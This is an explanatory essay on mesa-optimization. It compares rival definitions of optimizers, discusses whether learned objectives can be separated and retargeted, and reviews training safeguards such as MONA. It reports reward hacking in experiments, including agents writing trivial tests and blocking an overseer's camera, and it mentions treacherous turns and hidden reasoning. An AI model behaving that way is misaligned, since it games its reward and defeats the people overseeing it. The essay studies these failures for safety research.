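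## Is there a sharp line between optimizers and other systems?

Under the definition that Hubinger and colleagues used in 2019, an optimizer searches through options and scores them by an objective represented inside it. A tree does not do this, so it is not an optimizer, even though it grows new branches after a storm breaks them and still reaches its full height. The definition puts the tree in the same class as a bottle cap, which cannot repair itself. Other researchers, including one of the 2019 paper's authors, have proposed other boundaries, and these definitions classify many trained networks differently.

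### Recovering from disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on. For example, a building crew, its materials and its site form one optimizing system, because if someone knocks down a wall overnight, the crew rebuilds it the next day.

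Flint's simplest example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It lowers (y² − 2)² by repeatedly subtracting 0.001 times the slope, 4y(y² − 2), from its estimate y. If y starts at 1, the first step moves it to 1.004, and later steps bring it to 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3, the next step moves it to 2.916, and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. At this step size, some numbers don't lead to 1.414, although Flint treats every starting number as part of the basin. An estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, the other root, and an estimate of 100 makes later estimates grow in magnitude without limit.

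The bottle cap fails this definition because the water starts inside the bottle, and a drop that gets out doesn't return. Under the definition, Filan's other example, the liver, is a necessary part of an optimizing system made up of a person working to earn money and the surrounding economy, as a fuel pump is a necessary part of a moving car. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is "the optimizer". Some systems divide neatly into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, such as a robot and the vase it moves, but a tree does not.

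On this account, optimization comes in degrees. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system, since a barrier on the slope stops it. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom lets the system overcome more kinds of disturbance, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. But the system can now also fail if the robot's code is damaged.

### Solving a problem or steering the world

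Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2019 paper, argues in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) that people use the word for two different things. Some systems solve a computational optimization problem, like software that finds the most profitable production plan within fixed limits. Others push their environment toward an outcome, as people do. If someone connected the planning software's output to a robot's controls, there would be no reason to expect the robot to move toward anything in particular. A simple reinforcement-learning agent that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state learns to steer its environment toward reward, but Skalse says it does so without running an optimization algorithm inside. This second example is less clear than the first, because choosing the highest number in a row of the table is a very brief comparison of alternatives.

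Skalse argued against the assumption that a powerful enough problem solver would start to act on the world by itself. Some readers replied that the two senses of "optimizer" can overlap. Suppose a program looks for the fastest way to compute an answer by predicting how long each candidate method would take. The fastest method might be one that sends signals out through the computer's wiring and acquires more hardware. The commenter who proposed this case also noted that the program would not choose such a method for its speed if it estimated speed with a fixed formula that ignores these side effects. Whether the two senses overlap therefore depends on how people design the system.

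Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) draws a related distinction between two kinds of process. A selection process can produce a candidate, get a score for it and try another, and only its final output matters. A control process follows a single path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly ten courses and keep the best, so every decision matters and affects the options that remain. The two often occur together. A chess program is a controller, since it has to play one game well, but it uses selection to choose each move. Its search also needs a kind of control, because it has to choose which continuation to examine next and can't recover wasted time.

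Demski tried several ways to draw an exact boundary between selection and control, and found problems with each. Perfect feedback doesn't define selection, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, while game-tree search relies on rough estimates. Another candidate was that, in selection, trying one option never changes how good the others are. That is also true of the levers in a bandit problem, which Demski counts as control because every pull earns or loses reward. The best candidate was that a controller has to perform well throughout, while a selector only has to end well. Evolution doesn't fit this definition, since it clearly selects but has no final output. Demski suggested that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system instead of two kinds of system, but was still somewhat confused about the issue.

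### Judging from behavior

Other definitions depend only on a system's behavior. Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as having beliefs and goals when that description predicts its behavior well. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, which optimizes a function. They then use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each description given the system's behavior.

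MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of degree in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Roughly, it is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose an animal at a fork can see which path leads to food and takes that path 90% of the time. The goal "get food" then supports a prediction of 90% for that path, against 50% for a coin flip, and the average gain is

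$$1+0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.53\ \text{bits}$$

An animal choosing between two paths scores 1 bit if it always takes the correct one and 0 if it turns at random. An animal with an inborn habit of turning toward food gets the same score as one that imagines both paths and compares them.

### Seven systems under the rival definitions

The table applies the definitions to seven cases. Hubinger et al. and Flint classify the bottle cap themselves, and Demski classifies the first four cases. The other entries follow from the wording of the definitions, so they are more debatable.

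| System | Searches internally | Returns to a target | Solves a problem or steers | Selection or control | A goal predicts behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | no | no | neither | neither | only a trivial one |
| Thermostat and room | no | yes | steers | control | yes, but so does a one-line rule |
| Homing missile and target | no, if it uses a formula | yes | steers | control | yes |
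| Chess engine | yes | yes, from winnable positions | both | control using selection | yes |
| Policy copied from the engine | no | yes, less reliably | steers | control | yes |
| Network fitting a regression in context | disputed | barely | solves a problem | selection | only the goal of accuracy |
| Sokoban network | disputed | yes, unless a box is stuck | steers, arguably both | control with some selection | yes |

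Every definition excludes the bottle cap and includes the chess engine. The thermostat, the missile and the copied policy steer without searching. The copied policy is the hardest case for a behavioral test, because a perfect copy would choose the same moves as the engine and the test would classify both the same way. Real copies are imperfect, as the chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues was.

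The regression network does the opposite, fitting a model without steering anything outside itself. It also does badly on Flint's test. In the example with the line y = 3x, the network's prediction went from 6 to 9 to 10.5 on its way to 12. If someone reset the prediction to 0 after the first layer, the later layers would still add 3, then 1.5, and so on, and the prediction would approach 6. Nothing corrects the change because each layer works from the unexplained parts of the examples and doesn't use the prediction itself. The square-root program also performs gradient descent, but it recovers from such changes because it computes each step from its current estimate.

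Whether the Sokoban network counts as an optimizer depends on how strictly we define "search", because possible routes compete inside the network, but it doesn't score each complete plan.

### Reaching a target without comparing plans

A system can do well in situations it never encountered in training by measuring its distance from a target and acting to reduce that distance. In *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), Matthew Barnett describes a simulated lunar lander trained in a world where the landing pad is always red. The lander could learn three rules: steer left if the red ground is to the left, steer right if it is to the right, and descend if it is directly below.

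Suppose, to simplify, that each sideways correction halves the distance to the red ground:

1. The lander starts 80 meters away, farther than it ever did in training. It reads the direction and distance and moves to 40 meters.
2. It takes new readings and moves to 20 meters, then to 10.
3. A gust pushes it back to 40 meters. None of its rules mention gusts, but the next reading already includes the gust's effect, so it moves to 20, 10 and 5 meters.
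4. Once it is above the red ground, it descends.

The lander never predicts the result of a thrust or compares two thrusts. It recovers from the gust because the correction depends only on the remaining distance, whatever caused that distance.

Feedback of this kind has limits. If a steady wind pushes the lander 10 meters away from the pad after every correction, the lander gets stuck 20 meters out, because each correction brings it to 10 meters and the wind pushes it back to 20. A controller that also adds up its past errors can cancel a steady wind without searching. A ridge between the lander and the pad is harder to handle, because the lander has to move away from the pad to get around it, and no rule that always reduces the distance will do that. A planner with a map could find the detour. A rule such as "follow the ridge until it ends" could also work, but training would have to produce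 that rule.

### Controllers that head for the wrong place

If the landing pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will land skillfully in the crater. This is the same failure as in the red-door mazes, but the lander doesn't search. Barnett made the same point a month earlier in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), using the example of an agent that has to collect keys. A network that only learned to walk along walls and head for any key in sight could look as if it were planning to get keys.

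Barnett thinks that such systems could become very capable, because each rule could call a complicated subroutine, such as one that proves theorems or finds the fastest route to Paris. A commenter objected that finding the fastest route involves search. Barnett agreed that some subroutines might search, but said the fault would lie in the outer rules, which would direct a working search at the wrong thing. Hubinger argued that this is ordinary optimization with an objective that changes from case to case. He also thought, with considerable uncertainty, that a system needs optimization for its abilities to be robust enough to pose a serious risk.

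Barnett answered with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can write down an objective that this person maximizes, but one can do the same for a calculator, and the objective doesn't explain how either works. This is a good reply to the claim that every such agent has an objective, but it doesn't refute Hubinger's other claim. The lander shows that a simple controller can fail while still acting competently, but it doesn't show that a controller without any search could match a planner at difficult tasks.

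People call a trained system of this kind a mesa-controller. Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) uses the term broadly, for any effective strategy that steers toward an objective, including search, thermostat-like feedback and a memorized list of useful interventions. Richard Ngo pointed out that this definition includes every highly competent policy. Demski then proposed excluding totally myopic systems, which ignore later consequences. A system that answers each question well and does nothing else isn't steering the world, even if its answers are not what its designers wanted. A narrower definition includes only systems that use feedback without comparing plans, which covers the lander but not the chess engine.

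Training may well produce mesa-controllers more readily than searchers. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that, with a fixed amount of computation, a network that searches uses computation and memory that could have gone to running a better policy, and that pressure for short programs is too weak to make up for this loss. The argument doesn't apply to control, and the essay allows that gradient descent might favor controllers, even ones with several levels.

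A mesa-controller is probably less dangerous than a planner in one respect. Demski notes that a misaligned controller might do serious damage, but not by planning a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to stop. Planning one requires predicting how people will respond. A controller can still adapt, as the bandit networks did.

### A natural kind or a spectrum?

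Some people treat optimizers as a natural kind, a class whose members share a mechanism that explains many of their other properties. On this view, internal search explains why a system behaves coherently in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues reason that because a mesa-optimizer computes its behavior directly from its mesa-objective, its behavior should keep serving that objective more reliably than the base objective when conditions change. Search can also serve a new goal without retraining. If someone reversed the scoring rule in a chess engine, the same search would look for ways to lose, whereas a policy trained to copy the engine's moves would need new training data.

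The paper assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, though it notes in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The lander is evidence that search isn't necessary, at least for a simple target. A chess engine that searched with a contradictory scoring rule would show that search isn't sufficient.

The ability to take on a new goal also doesn't separate systems that search from those that don't. Flint calls this ability retargetability and defines it as whether a very small physical change can give a system a new target. Changing a few memory cells can send a robot after a different vase, but no such change makes a ball roll to a different place in its valley. A tree is in between, since retargeting it would require editing the genes in all its cells. A thermostat doesn't search, yet anyone can retarget it by turning the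 dial. Retargeting is easy when a system stores its target in one place, and both controllers and searchers can do that.

The alternative to a sharp line is a spectrum. An anonymous answer to the forum question *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* calls the definition an open research question, but says that a system is roughly more optimizer-like the more reliably it reaches its target from different starting conditions and despite obstacles. The amount of search also varies, since one can set Leela's search tree to any number of nodes.

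Search depth also varies by degree, and a small increase can matter more than the change from no search to some. Suppose the detour around the ridge takes six moves, and only the sixth brings the lander closer to the pad than it was at the start. A planner that looks five moves ahead and judges positions by distance would find no benefit in the detour, so it would stay where the feedback rule stays. A planner that looks six moves ahead would get past the ridge. The depth at which behavior suddenly changes depends on the obstacle.

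Mixed systems raise a further problem, because a system that rarely searches may still choose its most important actions by searching. Barnett argued that even humans don't fit the 2019 definition, since most human action is habitual and people usually consider at most three or four options when making a decision. A reply to his essay compares three imaginary prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all the time. Carol never does, though she would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day but spends one hour gathering information and working out how to escape. If the prison has five layers of security and each stops 90% of attempts, Carol has a 99.999% chance of staying inside. Alice and Bob will both look for a moment when all five layers fail together. Bob will take longer to find it, but a prison architect should still plan for him as for Alice.

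The example counts against using a simple average over behavior, which would place Bob near Carol. It doesn't restore a sharp line between optimizers and other systems, because Bob is dangerous only if his hour of planning is good enough. A prisoner who could think just one step ahead would be closer to Carol. How much a system searches and what the search can achieve are separate quantities, and both matter.

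The two views lead to different expectations about new situations. If optimizers are a natural kind, a network that contains a search should keep working well under changes that make a network of heuristics fail, though this holds only under some conditions. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* compares choosing a rock by weighing rocks directly on a balance with recording each rock's weight in a spreadsheet and searching that. The spreadsheet adds sources of error, such as bad data or a mix-up over which rock an entry describes. The essay notes that many feedback controllers work well even with a slightly wrong model of the system they control. Model errors affect a planner more, and in the Pac-Man experiments of Hamrick and colleagues, searching further with the learned model eventually made play worse. Search should therefore generalize better where detours matter and the model is accurate,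 and feedback may generalize better where the model is wrong.

The spectrum view better fits what researchers have found inside networks. Leela's look-ahead finds some winning moves that its later layers discard, and the Sokoban network compares pieces of routes rather than whole plans. Labeling either network "optimizer" or "not an optimizer" would not predict its next move. The natural-kind view still describes the extremes well, since a tree search and a table of stored moves differ in what they can do with a new scoring rule.

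On either view, a system that behaves well in training can still competently pursue the wrong target. The views differ on how to check for the problem. If danger came only from internal search, researchers could look for a search procedure and read its objective. Barnett objected that this would miss agents like the lander, which doesn't search. Hubinger replied that a short list of fixed rules is easy to read anyway. He was more worried about agents whose objectives change in response to their own optimization, as he thinks human objectives do, because the layers of rules and search would be hard to separate.

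## Would a learned optimizer have a separate objective inside it?

An optimizer's objective is separable if someone could change one part of the system, leave everything else alone, and get the same search working toward something else. A car's navigation system has a separable objective because the driver can enter a different address and the same program will find a route there just as well. Hubinger and colleagues define the mesa-objective as the criterion that a mesa-optimizer uses to choose among its options. A criterion can be spread over many parts of a system, so a trained network's mesa-objective may not be separable, although the term makes it easy to imagine something like a destination field.

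Some proposals for making AI safe depend on the answer. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, suggested retargeting a network's search. Researchers with good enough tools for looking inside networks would find the search process and the network's internal concept of something people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, and connect the two. People would then set the inner objective directly, which would eliminate the inner alignment problem. They would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence. The method also requires that researchers can replace the objective without rebuilding the search.

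### Where a route-finder keeps its aim

A* (pronounced "A-star") is a standard route-finding program that people write by hand. It keeps a list of places to examine next and gives each place n a score:

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

Here g is the cost of the route so far, and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. The program repeatedly takes the place with the lowest score off the list and adds its neighbors. It stops when the place it takes passes the goal test.

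The program's aim depends on its step costs as well as its goal test, which determines where the route must end. Suppose two roads lead to the same town. One is 6 kilometers long with a 5-dollar toll, and the other is 9 kilometers long and free. If the program counts only kilometers, it chooses the toll road. If it also counts each dollar as one kilometer, the toll road counts as 11 kilometers, so it chooses the free one.

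The estimate is specific to one goal, even though it looks like general knowledge of the terrain. For example, an agent might start in room 5 of a 15-room corridor, with an exit in room 15 and a storeroom in room 1. The program estimates each room's distance to the exit and examines 10 rooms before reaching the exit. If someone changes only the goal test, so that the program looks for the storeroom, the estimate still favors rooms near the exit, and the program examines all 14 other rooms before reaching the storeroom. With an estimate of the distance to the storeroom, it would examine only 4 rooms first.

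With enough time, the program still finds the shortest route to the storeroom, so the outdated estimate only causes unnecessary searching. Under a time limit, the estimate can also change what the agent does. If the program could examine only 10 rooms before sending the agent toward the one with the best score, the agent would walk toward the exit, which is no longer its goal.

The more accurate a learned estimate is, the more of the agent's aim it contains. In a winding maze, straight-line distance is a poor guide, so the program examines many dead ends. Training could replace the formula with a learned number for each room that estimates its true distance to the exit. If those numbers were perfect, the agent could move to the neighboring room with the lowest number, with almost no search. Changing the goal test would then affect little except where the agent stops.

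Chess engines have the same problem. A commenter on Wentworth's essay imagined changing Stockfish's goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Its search would still work, but its rules for quickly judging whether a move is likely to win would not help, and its stored table of endgames would be useless. Reversing the engine's score is an unusually easy change, because the same evaluation shows which side is winning and which is losing.

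In the same discussion, Rohin Shah argued that retargeting A* means changing both the goal and the estimate of the distance to it, and that it is unclear how to produce a good estimate for a complicated goal. Wentworth replied that straight-line distance is a useful estimate for any destination in a maze. That formula takes the goal as an input, so it adjusts when the goal changes, while a list of learned numbers does not. Whether the goal of A* can be separated from the rest of the search therefore depends on the form of the estimate.

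### One search for many goals

A single search procedure with a slot for the goal is shorter than separate procedures for each goal. Suppose a network needs routes to ten places in a maze of 1,000 rooms, and a route-finder takes 2,000 bits. Naming a room takes about 10 bits, so one route-finder with ten stored goals takes about 2,100 bits, while ten route-finders with built-in goals take about 20,000. Even a network with one final goal could use a slot to hold its current subgoal, since it can use the same search procedure for each subproblem.

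The case for a separate objective is stronger when the network is given its goal as an input. DeepMind's agent AdA received a description of its goal this way, and a language model usually gets its goal from the prompt. Training then rewards the network for carrying that information to wherever it makes its choices, which is roughly what a slot for an objective does.

However, a slot for the user's request is not a fixed mesa-objective, because the goal it holds can change without any change to the network's weights. A language model can write a poem and then repair a program. Shah distinguished a system that is, as a whole, a search for a single goal from one that formulates goals as it goes along and passes each to a search routine. He did not consider the second design a mesa-optimizer because he couldn't see what its mesa-objective would be. Wentworth had the second design in mind and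 proposed replacing only the goal of the outermost search, leaving the system free to set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a network could work this way but expected search to play a minor role in real systems, with most of their skill coming from heuristics tuned to the training tasks.

Their disagreement points to a problem with the idea of a separable mesa-objective. When a network has to pursue many changing goals, training favors a separate slot for the current goal, but what the slot holds is temporary. A single permanent goal is closer to the usual picture of a mesa-objective, but training then puts much less pressure on the network to store the goal separately.

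### One goal and many shortcuts

A network that always pursues the same goal gains nothing from being able to pursue another. Shah asked why gradient descent wouldn't then fill the search with shortcuts that work only for that goal. Another commenter thought such shortcuts multiply a search's speed, so a general procedure could not compete with a specialized one. Someone replied that the AI systems people worry about most have to handle many tasks, including new ones, and so can't be completely specialized. The objection is therefore strongest for narrow systems, such as game-playing networks.

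Values learned in advance also make it harder to separate a mesa-optimizer's aims from its knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as pre-computation: training can find which intermediate results usually help and make the mesa-optimizer value them directly. In their example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later before it learned to avoid doing so. Real children dislike pain. That dislike is an aim, but it also reflects the fact that injuries tend to reduce reproductive success.

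Researchers have looked for separable goals in small trained agents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that navigates mazes containing a piece of cheese. They found 11 channels that track the cheese's location, and they could steer the network by changing a single activation. They describe its goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", which suggests that a goal can be easy to change without being stored in one place. But because these channels track where the cheese is, changing them may alter only the location the network heads for, while its goal is still to reach the cheese.

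*Searching for Goals*, a blog post, reports a more direct attempt at retargeting. The researchers trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters to play Craftax, a two-dimensional, Minecraft-inspired game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Probes could predict which of several goals the agent was likely to pursue, but probes given only the agent's observations did equally well. Steering the agent along the directions the probes had learned did not change its goals.

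Editing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent further on a single reward, such as one for killing cows, while penalizing large changes to the weights. They then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough for it to match the retrained copy on the new reward. However, these weights may hold stronger habits instead of a goal. The researchers concluded that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and no long-range planning that could serve a new one. They also concluded that it is unclear how to give the agent an arbitrary goal this way. The study is therefore better evidence about goals in a network that doesn't search than about a mesa-optimizer.

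### The missing step penalty

The Sokoban network is a better test because researchers know much more about how it chooses its moves. Its path channels hold partial routes that grow from boxes and targets until they meet, and activations for competing directions on a square suppress each other. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward for taking a given action in a given state. Targets produce positive activation, and obstacles produce negative. Both spread along a route, much as value spread back from the exit in the maze of 1,000 rooms, and the network generally follows the direction with the higher activation.

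A true Q-function would assign lower values to longer routes, because the agent lost 0.1 points with every step. Suppose that one box remains, that placing it earns 11 points in total, and that it can reach the target in 7 pushes or in 13. Ignoring the steps the agent takes to get into position, the short route scores 11 − 0.7 = 10.3 points and the long one 11 − 1.3 = 9.7. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such penalty in the path activations. The network usually takes short routes anyway, because each operation extends a route by one square, so the shorter route tends to connect first and its activation then suppresses the other.

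They tested this explanation on a level with two routes of 7 and 13 squares. They set the network's starting state to hold all but two squares of each route. The network chose the 13-square route, which reached the target with stronger activation. When the starting state was missing three squares of the long route and two of the short one, the network chose the short route. In this test, the network preferred the route that was quicker to complete, regardless of total length. The result comes from one level with a starting state set by hand, so it is weak evidence of how often the network takes long routes in ordinary play.

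Breadth-first search, one of the simplest route-finding methods, finds short routes in a similar way. It examines every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The route it finds is always as short as possible, although the program contains no step penalties and never compares the lengths of two routes. Its preference for short routes comes from the order in which it explores. To make it prefer safe routes instead, a programmer would have to change the procedure, because the program has no penalties to edit.

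Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose learned value function differs from the training reward, "albeit in benign ways". Whether this amounts to a different goal depends on what counts as the mesa-objective. If it is only the value in the path activations, the objective is to find a valid route of any length. If it is everything that determines which route wins, it also includes the race between routes, and the network's criterion roughly matches the step penalty on ordinary levels but departs from it when a long route gets a head start. The definition in the 2019 paper allows both readings.

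On either reading, the difference is much milder than in the red-door example, where the agent heads for the wrong object, because the Sokoban network still pushes boxes onto targets. This case fits what Hubinger and colleagues call approximate alignment, in which the mesa-objective is roughly the base objective but the network doesn't represent it exactly.

The penalty may also act elsewhere in the network. A separate output predicts the agent's future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would make it sensitive to path length. Training uses this prediction, but the agent doesn't use it to choose moves. The agent sometimes switches between boxes partway through in a way that shortens its walk, and the researchers can't explain how it decides to do this. Retrained versions of the network stood still more often when the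 penalty for doing so was smaller. So there is good evidence that the path activations leave out the penalty, but the penalty may still influence what the network does.

The network's aim doesn't look easy to separate from its search. Targets both start and stop routes, so sending the boxes somewhere else would mean changing both effects consistently. Marking a different square as a target in the input would be easier, but the network would still aim to push boxes onto targets. *Searching for Goals* describes retargeting as infeasible in the network's environment.

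### Does search bring a coherent objective?

Hubinger and colleagues were ultimately worried about systems that optimize for a coherent but unsafe objective. An objective is coherent, roughly, if one ranking of outcomes explains the system's choices across different situations. Their assumption that search leads to such objectives is unproven, and they said it probably needed further work.

A search that scores all its candidates by one rule can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in the same run. But the rule may change from one run to the next. Mini and colleagues concluded that their maze network pursues several goals depending on the context, and a network that searched could do the same. It would choose well by its current rule each time, but no single objective would explain all its choices. The Sokoban network has a further problem, because it doesn't rank whole plans.

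The assumption would gain support if researchers could read an objective from a network's internals and use it to predict what the network will do in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors in training, but later vacuums the soil in a potted plant if it finds that this collects more. Finding a new means to the same end would be evidence of a coherent objective, particularly if researchers had predicted it. It would also be evidence if changing one internal representation gave the network a goal it had never trained on and it pursued that goal with its usual skill, including around obstacles. An edit that worked only for familiar goals, as in Craftax, would be weaker evidence, because it might only strengthen existing habits.

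Inconsistent trade-offs would count against the assumption. If the Sokoban agent took ten extra steps to place a box in one level but refused a five-step detour for the same gain in another, no fixed exchange rate between boxes and steps would explain both choices. Taufeeque and colleagues found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, in ways that don't correspond to the best plan.

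Such changes might only be mistakes in pursuing one objective. Extra thinking time, which already helps the network solve more levels, could help distinguish the two explanations. If the network chose the same plan for nearly identical levels after a few free steps, its earlier choices were probably mistakes from too little thinking time. If its choices kept changing, that would suggest that the criterion itself depends on irrelevant details.

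## Can design choices keep learned optimizers from forming?

If designers could reliably stop training from producing mesa-optimizers, they wouldn't have to work out what objective such a system has or how to change it. Most proposals would weaken one of the conditions that favor search, such as varied tasks or distant rewards. The evidence for them is mostly indirect, because few experiments have trained the same network with and without a safeguard and then examined both versions for internal search.

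### Narrow tasks

Since varied tasks seem to favor search, Hubinger and colleagues suggested training each system on a highly restricted set of tasks. They cited Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes a future of many separate AI services, such as a translator, a chip designer and a service that develops new services. Together, these could do everything a general system could, without any single agent pursuing long-term goals. The services could still use search, since Drexler's argument depends on their tasks being bounded.

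A narrow task can still include varied problems. The Sokoban network trained on a single game, yet it provides some of the best evidence of learned search, because every level needs its own solution. Restricting a network to a narrow task should therefore work best for jobs like reading handwritten digits, where the same features help with nearly every case, and less well for route planning or chip design, where a good answer in one case may be useless in the next.

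Developers have also moved in the opposite direction, training general language models on broad collections of text and then specializing them with instructions or further training. This lets a model apply what it learned from common tasks to rare ones, for which a separate service would have little training data. But specializing mainly narrows how the model is used, so a model that answers only tax questions may still have any search procedures its broad training produced.

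### A charge for running time

Search usually takes more steps than looking up a stored answer, so a penalty on running time should push training toward heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues warn that such a penalty also has a drawback, because any search that remains will tend to use goals that are quick to check.

Suppose three networks look for doors in mazes where nearly all the red things are doors. A careful searcher checks whether each possible destination really is a door. It always succeeds and takes 2,000 steps per maze. A red-seeker compares the same destinations but checks only their color, so it takes 80 steps and succeeds in 99% of mazes. A rule-follower compares nothing, takes 20 steps and succeeds in 90%. If success earns 1 point, their average scores after a charge for each step are:

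| Charge per step | Careful searcher | Red-seeker | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.002 | −3.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Even a tiny penalty makes the red-seeker the best of the three, and it stays ahead until the penalty reaches 0.0015. In that range, the penalty favors a system that still searches, but for the wrong goal. A larger penalty favors the rule-follower, which fails ten times as often as the red-seeker.

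In a standard transformer, every forward pass takes the same amount of computation, so a developer who wants to limit computation would have to penalize layers or written tokens. Penalizing tokens could backfire by rewarding a model for reasoning inside the forward pass instead of in text. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, OpenAI researchers attribute the decline in readable reasoning partly to efforts to save computation.

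### Small networks without memory

Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer. But such a model is useless for inputs it has never seen. A less extreme option is to make networks small and remove their memory. Memory helps a network search by letting it save intermediate results and continue later.

The Sokoban experiments suggest that limiting a network's size or memory has drawbacks and may not prevent learned search. A smaller version of the recurrent network did much worse on new levels than on its training levels. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning even in a ResNet, which has no memory between moves, and a six-layer transformer learned to search graphs. If a small network still learns to search, its size can make that search less safe, because a network that can't represent the base objective accurately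 has to use an approximation.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called a network that stores information from one episode to the next "completely hypothetical", but AI agents can now keep notes between sessions. Sheffield and colleagues distinguish stored internal states, which lengthen a model's hidden chain of computation, from notes in ordinary text, which don't. Developers could therefore keep much of memory's usefulness by allowing it only as text.

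### Search that people write

Hubinger and colleagues also suggested building search into the system, as AlphaZero's programmers did, so that learning its own search would improve the network's performance less. Designers can also specify the built-in search's objective directly, or train a separate model to predict the reward and have the search maximize those predictions.

Training a model to predict the reward can distinguish objectives that lead to the same behavior. In the example of the button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later, a policy that values button presses behaves identically to one that values lamplight. But a model that predicts a reward at the moment of the press is ten seconds early, so training corrects it. The red-door mazes are harder because a model that predicts a reward for reaching anything red makes no errors in training, and a built-in search would then head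 for red objects. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that training data can't determine what the model will predict in unfamiliar situations.

Leela's network normally works inside a hand-written tree search, yet it still learned to look ahead, probably because it trained on that search's results. The built-in search may have reduced how much look-ahead the network learned, but nobody has compared Leela with an otherwise identical network trained without tree search.

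Built-in search also needs a way to predict what each action will do. Programmers can write down the rules of chess, but not the rules of a business negotiation. A learned model can make these predictions instead, although its errors accumulate as the search goes deeper, as they did in the Pac-Man experiments.

### Short-sighted training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed removing distant rewards from training in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how promising it looks:

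$$\text{ordinary: } r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \qquad \text{MONA: } r_t+A(s_t,a_t)$$

Here r is the reward, γ the discount, and A the overseer's approval of taking action a in state s. The overseer may think far ahead, but later results never affect the credit for an earlier action.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. Suppose programs pass thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the later success, so trivial tests earn 1.0 on average and thorough ones 0.6. Under MONA, the tests earn only the overseer's score, which might be 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.3 for trivial ones. In the actual experiment, ordinary training led the model to write tests that were too easy, and MONA avoided this.

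The researchers also tested a two-step loan review and a small grid world. In the grid world, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera's view with a box so that it could push in more boxes. MONA prevented this without the overseer having to recognize the trick. All three settings are small and were designed to contain such a trick, so they don't show how MONA would affect training on realistic long tasks.

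The main drawback is that the agent can no longer learn a good strategy just because it works. If the overseer doesn't recognize an unusual but excellent first move, the agent won't learn it. Basing approval on how similar actions turned out would help, but it could bring back the tricks MONA is meant to prevent.

MONA limits what training rewards, but the network can still search when it chooses an action. It can generate several possible actions, predict the overseer's approval of each, and pick the best. If the overseer looks ahead, the network may even need to do the same to predict that approval, much as Leela learned look-ahead from the results of a tree search. A single step can also be long enough for search, since a model that writes a whole program in one step can compare many designs before it finishes. MONA should therefore make training less likely to produce harmful plans that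 span several steps, but we have little reason to expect fewer mesa-optimizers.

### Predictors that don't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present a research plan for building AI that explains and predicts instead of acting. Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference system that answers questions using those theories. Its answers would be probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Scientists could use it for research, and it could also check other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm.

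This approach weakens the pressure to steer the world, because training would score the system on its explanations and predictions, not on what happens after people hear them. The pressure to search remains, because many theories could explain the same data, and a system that generates candidate theories and keeps the ones that fit is searching. It would be an optimizer in Skalse's problem-solving sense, though not in his sense of steering the environment. Predicting people might also require it to model their planning.

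Predictions can affect the world as well. A public forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. If training rewarded a system for how accurate such forecasts proved after publication, it could favor self-fulfilling ones. Designers can avoid this by scoring predictions only on data that the predictions couldn't have influenced.

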